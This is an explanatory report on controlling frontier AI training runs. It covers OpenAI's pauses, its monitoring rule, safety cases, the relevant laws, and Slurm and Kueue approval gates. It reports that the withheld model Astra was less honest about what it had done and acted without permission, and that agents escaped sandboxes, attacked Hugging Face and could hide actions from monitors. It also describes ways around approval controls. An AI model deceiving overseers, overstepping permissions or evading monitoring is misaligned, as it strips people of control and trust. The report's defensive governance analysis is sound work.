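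The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from OpenAI's training pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Astra wasn't among the models whose training had been paused. In tests, it had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI still hoped to use Astra's base model for further RL runs, so cancelling the release didn't end that line of training.

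OpenAI's August posts don't name the person who ordered the pauses or mention a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive or a designated deputy. The company's researchers may well have asked for the pauses first, but that isn't documented.

### The 30-minute rule

A chief executive is too slow a safeguard if a model is already attacking another system. On 18 August, OpenAI published a rule that lets staff stop a run without waiting for a decision from the top:

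1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity every time it produces a token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and its available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern.
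3. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams.
4. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. This makes sense because a short pause does little harm compared with an attack on another company. A one-hour pause in Microsoft AI's largest RL job, which used 4,864 GPUs, would waste about $7,300 to $14,600 of compute at the GPU prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5.

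The two periods could add up to an hour between detection and a pause. That would be much faster than in July, when more than a week passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI's decision to stop the evaluations. But the hour begins only when the monitoring system detects something. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of its motives. In October, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

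Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot. At that rate, monitoring the 4,096 GPUs that produced attempts in Microsoft AI's job would take the equivalent of about 820 more GPUs.

The monitoring requirement covers all tool use by Astra, as well as RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, use tools. It doesn't cover pre-training. A researcher who started an unapproved pre-training run on thousands of GPUs, or used unfiltered data about chemical weapons, wouldn't set off an alert under this rule, because the model wouldn't be taking actions.

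OpenAI has since made some stops faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A human still has to give that order, and deciding to do so could take far longer than 35 seconds.

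### Safety cases before training continues

The 30-minute rule deals with problems after they appear. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases to set out why a system is safe enough and what evidence supports each step. For an RL run, one claim might be that the model can't reach the internet. The evidence might include the network's design and the results of tests in which other models tried to get out. The case would also need to explain how staff would find out if the claim were false, and how quickly they could stop the run.

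A safety case needs testing as well as argument, as OpenAI's experience shows. One written in early September might have described the sandboxes accurately and still reached the wrong conclusion, because agents later found ways out that the company hadn't known about.

The word "continuing" matters in this proposal because RL changes what a model can do, and an argument that was sound at the start of a run may be out of date two weeks later. A company could require a new case at certain checkpoints or whenever the model gains access to a new tool, but not for routine restarts after hardware failures.

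In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought fully implementing it would vastly improve on existing practice. The proposal covers only RL, so a developer could follow it completely and still start a very large pre-training run without a safety case.

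A company also has a commercial reason to accept a weak case if its competitors are still training. Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. The proposal left open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass it.

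### What the law requires

Companies do not need a regulator's approval to start a large training run in the EU, California or New York. Laws there require companies to assess risks, publish information and report certain events, but the company decides whether to start the run.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer may give notice before training ends, but the run doesn't have to wait for a reply. The main pre-training phase of MAI-Base-1, at about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, wouldn't have reached this threshold by itself. Developers of models above the threshold have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can order them to withdraw a model from the EU market.

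California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The duty to follow the framework could in principle make a company's own promise to stop training legally binding. But OpenAI complies through its Frontier Governance Framework, and its promise to halt development is in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that can go beyond legal requirements, so a California court might not enforce that promise.

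New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has broadly similar requirements for publishing frameworks and reporting incidents. It doesn't require a licence for training either.

The United States had no general federal approval requirement when OpenAI delayed Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That same month, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wanted those rules to depend on what a model can do, which would be difficult to apply before the model is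 trained.

### Announced holds and technical blocks

When a company announces that a run is on hold, it has withdrawn the go-ahead, but the scheduler will still accept the job if the team keeps its access and quota. An administrator can enforce the hold by reducing the queue's quota to zero or removing the team's access to it. Another method is to make the model unavailable. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If the quarantine cut off all access, nobody could continue training that model, whatever their quota, but it wouldn't prevent a new run from scratch.

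Cancelling the current job may not stop a training run. Suppose a team has submitted four seven-day Slurm jobs, each set to start when the previous one ends for any reason. If a manager asks an operator to cancel the first job, Slurm will treat it as finished and start the second. The operator has to cancel or hold all four. If the system restarts failed training automatically, someone may also need to turn off the restart software.

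Stopping a run requires system permissions as well as a decision to stop it. On a Slurm cluster, a safety team that receives an alert overnight needs either operator privileges or a quick way to reach someone who has them. OpenAI's post on the 30-minute rule names the teams expected to act, but doesn't explain how they pause a run or whether one team can do it if the others disagree.

A technical block can fail too, because the administrator who set the quota to zero can raise it again, possibly without asking the person who ordered the hold. Scheduler records would help an auditor check whether the hold worked, because they list which jobs ran on the affected queues and who submitted them. The auditor would also need the cloud provider's records if staff could create machines outside the scheduler.

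## Requiring a second approval before a large job starts

An organisation can add a second approver to Slurm or Kubernetes with fairly little code. Suppose a company wants someone other than the submitter to approve every job on 256 GPUs or more. The 32-node job from the earlier examples uses exactly 256 GPUs, so the researcher would have to wait for a colleague to approve it.

### Holding the job in Slurm

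The company could use one of Slurm's submit plugins, which runs a short script in the Lua programming language. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller runs the script on every submission, whichever command the user typed, so `salloc` doesn't avoid it. This illustration assumes eight GPUs per node:

```lua
function slurm_job_submit(job_desc, part_list, submit_uid)
  -- Refuse jobs that do not state a number of nodes
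  if job_desc.max_nodes == slurm.NO_VAL then
    slurm.log_user("Please state the number of nodes")
    return slurm.ERROR
  end
  -- Hold jobs on 32 nodes (256 GPUs) or more
  if job_desc.max_nodes >= 32 then
    job_desc.priority = 0
    slurm.log_user("Held until a second person approves it")
  end
  return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

The script has to refuse jobs with no stated number of nodes because it sees only what the user specified. Otherwise someone could request 256 GPUs without mentioning nodes, and the size test would miss the job. With the script in place, a launch goes like this:

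1. The researcher types `sbatch train.sh`, as before.
2. The controller runs the script, which sets the job's priority to zero. This puts the job on hold.
3. The researcher gets a job number and the message about approval. Her job uses no GPUs while it waits.
4. A colleague with operator privileges reads the request and types `scontrol release` with the job number.
5. The job joins the queue and starts when 32 nodes are free.

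The script can't itself wait for the colleague's approval. The controller runs one copy of the script at a time and can do little else until it finishes, so a script that paused for an hour would block everyone's jobs.

The researcher can't release the job herself. A change to Slurm's code, described in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *job_submit*, makes a hold set by a submit plugin count as an administrator's hold rather than the user's own. In a support ticket, SchedMD's *Using scontrol top for many jobs leads to held job state* (2017), a user's jobs were accidentally placed on an administrator's hold, and Slurm rejected his request to release one.

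The company also needs to write a function that the controller runs when someone changes an existing job. Without it, the researcher might be able to submit a one-node job and raise it to 32 nodes while it is still in the queue.

### Waiting for approval in Kueue

Kueue has a feature designed for outside decisions. As Kueue's *Admission Check* explains, an administrator can attach a check to a cluster queue, and Kueue then admits a job only after the check has passed. A separate program, called a controller, decides whether it passes. Kueue's *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller* lists two that come with the software. One arranges for extra machines and the other sends jobs to other clusters, so the company would have to write its own for human approval. The sequence could be:

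1. The researcher submits her manifest, and Kueue keeps the job suspended.
2. When her team has enough quota, Kueue reserves 256 GPUs and marks the check as pending.
3. The controller multiplies the number of pods by the GPUs in each. If the total is below 256, it passes the job at once.
4. For a larger job, it sends the request to the approvers and waits for one of them, other than the submitter, to record a decision.
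5. If the approver agrees, the controller marks the check as ready and Kueue admits the job. If the approver refuses, Kueue deactivates the job and releases the quota.

Because Kueue reserves quota before it runs the check, a job that waits 12 hours for approval ties up 3,072 GPU-hours of its team's quota. The controller can avoid this by setting the check to "retry", which releases the quota until a later attempt. Kueue's *KEP-993*, the original design for these checks, lets a job preempt others by default before anyone has approved it. A company would need to test whether its version of Kueue does this.

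Kubernetes' own admission policies can reject a job at submission but can't keep it waiting. A policy could reject large jobs that lack an approval number, but the researcher could type any number, so another program would have to verify it. Admission policies are more useful for blocking ways around the approval check, such as submitting a job without a queue name. But Kueue's sample policy for this applies only in namespaces that an administrator has labelled, so a large job in an unlabelled namespace could still avoid the check.

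If the company launched its large runs from a pipeline, it might not have to write a controller. Alauda's *Manual Approval Gate for Tekton Pipelines* describes an add-on for Tekton, a system for running pipelines on Kubernetes. The add-on pauses a pipeline until a set number of people have approved the next step, and records who approved it.

### Who could override the rule

| Person | In Slurm | In Kueue |
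|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Can't release a held job | Can't pass the check, but may be able to avoid it in an unlabelled namespace |
| Team lead | May be able to release the team's jobs, as an account coordinator | Usually can't change the cluster queue |
| Operator or queue administrator | Can release any job, probably including their own | Can remove the check from a queue |
| Cluster administrator | Can edit or replace the script | Can change the queue, the controller or the recorded decision |

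The entry for team leads is based on Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Added the authority for users with AdminLevel's defined in the SLURM db*, which records another change to Slurm. The change let account coordinators, as well as operators and administrators, use commands that affect jobs. According to Ubuntu's manual page, only a system administrator can release a job that an administrator has held. The company should therefore test what a coordinator can do before relying on the hold.

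If an operator can release her own job, she can follow the procedure without involving anyone else. The company could prevent this by choosing approvers who can't submit large jobs. It could also let only a small program release jobs, and have that program first check that the submitter and the approver are different people.

Both systems are hard to switch off by accident. If someone deletes the Lua script while Slurm's controller is running, Slurm keeps using the last working version. If Kueue can't find the check or its controller isn't active, the whole queue stops admitting jobs. But an administrator can deliberately replace the script with one that has no size test, or remove the check from the queue in a single edit.

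The company can make unapproved jobs harder to hide by requiring review for changes to the script and by comparing each day's jobs with the recorded approvals. Someone other than the administrators should control that comparison. A determined administrator could still start an unapproved job, so the rule protects better against mistakes and overconfident colleagues than against sabotage by administrators.

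### How many requests there would be

Meta's data from the larger of its two research clusters give a rough idea of the work involved. With 16,000 GPUs at 83% utilisation and about 66% of GPU time going to jobs on 256 GPUs or more, these jobs used about

$$16{,}000 \times 0.83 \times 24 \times 0.66 \approx 210{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours a day}.$$

A job on 256 GPUs that runs for 24 hours uses 6,144 GPU-hours, so there would be at most about 34 such jobs a day. Many would use more than 256 GPUs, which would reduce the number. The average duration affects the number more, but Meta doesn't give it for jobs of this size.

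| Average duration | Most jobs per day | Review time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 411 | 68 hours |
| 6 hours | 137 | 23 hours |
| 24 hours | 34 | 6 hours |
| 3 days | 11 | 2 hours |
| 7 days, the longest Meta allowed | 5 | 50 minutes |

The table assumes that the cluster's mix of jobs barely changes from day to day and that automatic restarts need no new approval. However long the jobs run on average, the number of reviews can't be much above 720 a day, because over 90% of the cluster's 7,200 daily jobs were smaller than one server. If the average is 24 hours, the reviews would take one person most of a day. They would cover compute worth between $315,000 and $630,000 a day at the prices Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, so the reviewer's salary is unlikely to be the main objection to a second approval.

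The rule would be much less practical if large jobs lasted only two hours on average. Large jobs can be short when engineers are debugging them, since a job may crash after five minutes and need a small fix. The company could approve a period of debugging instead of each attempt, for example by letting one engineer use up to 512 GPUs until the end of the day.

A higher threshold would reduce the approval work further. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* reports that jobs on about 4,000 GPUs used 12% of the compute. If each ran for 24 hours, about three would start each week. But with that threshold, the jobs that used the other 88% of the compute would not need a second approval.

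A frontier developer today may have many times as many GPUs as this cluster, and AI agents may submit more jobs than people did in Meta's study. With 160,000 GPUs and the same mix of jobs, a threshold of 256 GPUs would produce up to 340 requests a day instead of 34. A company that size would probably choose a higher threshold, because 256 GPUs would be a much smaller share of its total.

### Shared clusters that already require approval

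The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, lets outside researchers use its Slurm cluster for free-standing projects that its staff have approved in advance. Staff must also approve, case by case, any job that runs for more than 48 hours. But researchers with project access have no cap on GPUs or GPU-hours, so a very large job could run for 47 hours without separate approval if enough GPUs were free.

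The projects must be about AI safety, and the organisation excludes work that improves AI's general capabilities. Its staff therefore consider what the compute is for, which is unusual among shared clusters. They review projects rather than individual jobs, so someone who trained a different kind of model could lose access only after staff found out.

Supercomputing centres restrict large jobs mainly to avoid wasting machines. On Frontera, TACC's supercomputer in Texas, jobs on 513 to 2,048 nodes have a restricted queue. TACC's *Running Jobs* tells users to request access with evidence that they are ready for jobs this large, usually measurements of how their program performs as they add nodes. CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre, requires users to ask staff for a special service class if a job needs more than 32 nodes or 24 hours.

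Access to a queue or service class may cover many later jobs, so these centres may be approving a person or program more than an individual launch. This takes less work than approving each job, but the approver may not know when a particular job starts or what it does.

A low cap on how many GPUs each person can use can also make separate approvals less necessary. Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster* describes a 40-GPU cluster where staff review the project, and then each person can normally use eight GPUs and each team 16. A low-priority queue has almost no quotas, but other jobs can preempt the jobs in it. The same method would suit an AI company whose researchers mostly run small experiments, though someone would still have to grant exceptions to the cap for the company's largest runs.

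These examples show that users will accept limits and occasional delays on a shared cluster. They are weaker evidence that an AI company would, because universities and nonprofits don't risk a competitor launching a product first while a job waits.

### Google's check on code

Google checks jobs when they start, but it mainly checks where their code came from. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the system as it was in May 2024. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is meant to stop an employee who acts alone, or someone using a stolen account, from reaching user data through jobs on Borg, Google's cluster manager. Under the default policy, the process is:

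1. An engineer writes code, and at least one other engineer approves it.
2. A locked-down build system turns the code into a program and signs a record of exactly what went into it.
3. Someone submits a job that runs the program under the identity of a particular service.
4. Borg's controller asks BAB whether the program and its configuration meet that service's policy.
5. If they do, Borg gives the job the credentials it needs to contact other services, and starts it. If they don't, the job doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it was otherwise allowed to.

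The policy also requires review of any command-line value changed at launch, so the override in the earlier example that swapped filtered training data for unfiltered data would have failed. Changes to a policy need review too, which makes it harder for one person to weaken the rule before breaking it.

In an emergency, a Google developer can use a special flag to run unreviewed code but has to give a reason. BAB logs the reason with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. At least once a day, it also checks running jobs against current policies, partly to find jobs that started this way.

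BAB applies to all services on Borg, but it doesn't require a colleague to review every training job. Development jobs without access to sensitive data can have fewer controls, and some services have a policy that turns BAB off entirely. Google also says that human review before deployment is poorly suited to "iterative development of machine learning code." It uses alternative controls there, but doesn't describe them.

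A Google researcher can therefore probably start an ordinary training experiment without a colleague's review. It is less clear whether this is also true of a final run of a Gemini model, since Google doesn't discuss such runs. The code may no longer be changing several times a day by that stage, which would weaken the reason for the exception. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work at Google Cloud, say Google was still using Binary Authorization in November 2025.

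### Splitting a run into smaller jobs

A researcher could avoid a 256-GPU threshold by requesting 248 GPUs or submitting several smaller jobs. Frontera's published limits, for example, cap each job in the normal queue at 512 nodes but let one person use 1,024 nodes there at once. Two 512-node jobs would therefore use as many nodes as a single job that needs access to the restricted queue.

Splitting the training of one model this way is awkward, because the scheduler won't normally start separate jobs at the same time. But many research projects consist of separate experiments anyway, and a researcher could run 20 of them on 128 GPUs each without reaching the threshold.

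A company can account for simultaneous jobs by applying the threshold to the total number of GPUs each person or project is using. In Slurm, it could set a group limit on ordinary jobs and make a separate service class available once someone approves the extra GPUs. The limit should cover the project as well as the person, because otherwise four colleagues could each submit a quarter of the work without needing approval.

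Splitting work over time is easier. A job on 128 GPUs that restarts from its checkpoints for four weeks uses 86,016 GPU-hours, twice as much as a 256-GPU job that runs for one week. Only the 256-GPU job would need approval. To catch the longer job, the company would need a cumulative budget, such as requiring approval for any project to use more than 40,000 GPU-hours in a month.

Slurm can enforce a compute budget with a cap on GPU-minutes if an administrator turns off the setting that gradually reduces recorded past use. Kueue's quotas have no such cap, but its design document gives a weekly budget as an example of what an admission check could enforce. The check's controller would read past use from the company's monitoring system. In either system, a budget triggers the second approval only after a project has used a lot of compute, so it works best together with a limit on job size.

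### Restarts and urgent fixes

Large jobs fail too often for a person to approve every restart. At Meta, a job that Slurm requeued after a hardware failure kept its job number, so an approval tied to that number would still apply. The Lua script runs when a job is submitted, so an automatic requeue probably wouldn't trigger it again.

Under Kueue's original design, preempting a job clears the results of its checks, and the job has to pass them again before it restarts. The controller should therefore store each approval and look it up when the job returns. Otherwise, a job preempted overnight might have to wait until an approver is available.

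The stored approval needs limits. For a three-week run, it might cover one version of the code and data, and up to 8,192 GPUs and five million GPU-hours. Under Meta's seven-day rule, the run would need at least three jobs, which could all use the same approval. A much larger or longer run would need a new one.

The same tools let the company withdraw an approval. In Slurm, a running job that is put on hold keeps running but can't start again after it is requeued. To stop the job immediately, an operator can use `scontrol requeuehold`, which puts it back in the queue and holds it there. In Kueue, marking a job as inactive stops it and keeps it out of the queue. A safety team could use either method to enforce a decision to pause a run.

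An engineer may also need to fix a crashed run at night, while thousands of GPUs sit idle. Google's emergency procedure is a good model. The engineer could restart the run without approval, give a reason and have a colleague review the change the next day. The company could limit this exception to runs that already have approval and are restarted at the same size or smaller. If engineers use the exception every week, the company probably needs an approver on call.

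### Approval without scrutiny

An approver who gets 34 requests a day may start to accept them all after a glance. Most requests will be reasonable, so this habit will usually look correct. An approver may also find it hard to refuse a teammate when both of them need the results.

The review is more useful when the approver has a specific question to answer. Frontera's staff ask for evidence that a program can use more than 512 nodes, which is easier to assess than whether a job is a good idea. An AI company could ask the approver to confirm that the run is in the project's plan, that the requested size matches the plan, and that the run uses the expected code and data versions. For the few largest runs, it could require approval from someone outside the project.

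The company could also check whether approvers are paying attention. If they approve nearly every request within seconds, they probably aren't reading the requests. The company could occasionally submit a request with a deliberate mistake, such as ten times the planned number of GPUs, and see whether anyone notices.

Even a quick approval has some value because a second person knows about the job and is on record as approving it. This would help with a mistyped number or a run that management hasn't agreed to. It would do little about harmful code hidden in a shared library, or about interference with a job after it starts, which is what ByteDance accused its intern of.

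### Approving compute and approving code

A size threshold controls how much compute someone can use, while a system like Google's controls what their jobs run. The two methods address different risks:

| Risk | Approval of the amount of compute | Approval of code and configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Someone requests ten times too many GPUs | Likely to catch it | Catches it if the size is in the reviewed configuration |
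| A large run starts before leaders have agreed to it | Can prevent it | Doesn't prevent it if the code is already approved |
| A researcher changes the data path at launch | Misses it unless the approver sees the settings | Likely to catch it |
| Someone adds harmful code to a shared library | Misses it | May catch it |
| A small job removes a model's safeguards | Misses it because the job is below the threshold | May catch it if the rule covers small jobs |
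| Someone replaces the data at an approved path | Misses it | Misses it unless the approval covers the data's version |

Removing a model's safeguards could take very little compute compared with training the model, so no practical size threshold would catch it. Restricting access to the model's weights is better protection. Conversely, even if a company reviewed every line of its training library, an engineer could still use the approved version to start an unplanned run on 8,000 GPUs.

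For large jobs, the company could combine both methods. The request would name a commit, an image digest, a settings file and a data version, and the approval would apply only to that combination. Parts of this already exist for Kubernetes. *Kube Policies BinauthZ* describes how Block, a payments company, added a check of each image's signature before a container can run, because Kubernetes doesn't verify who built or reviewed an image. Small experiments could still run without either approval, so researchers would keep most of their current freedom.

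Interactive sessions don't fit this arrangement, because nobody knows in advance what the user will run. In Slurm, the submit script also gets less information about them, because `salloc`, unlike `sbatch`, doesn't send the user's environment settings to the controller. The company could limit interactive sessions to fewer than 256 GPUs. Engineers who need to debug at full scale would then need a time-limited exception. The approver would approve the amount of compute and trust the engineer to decide what to run.
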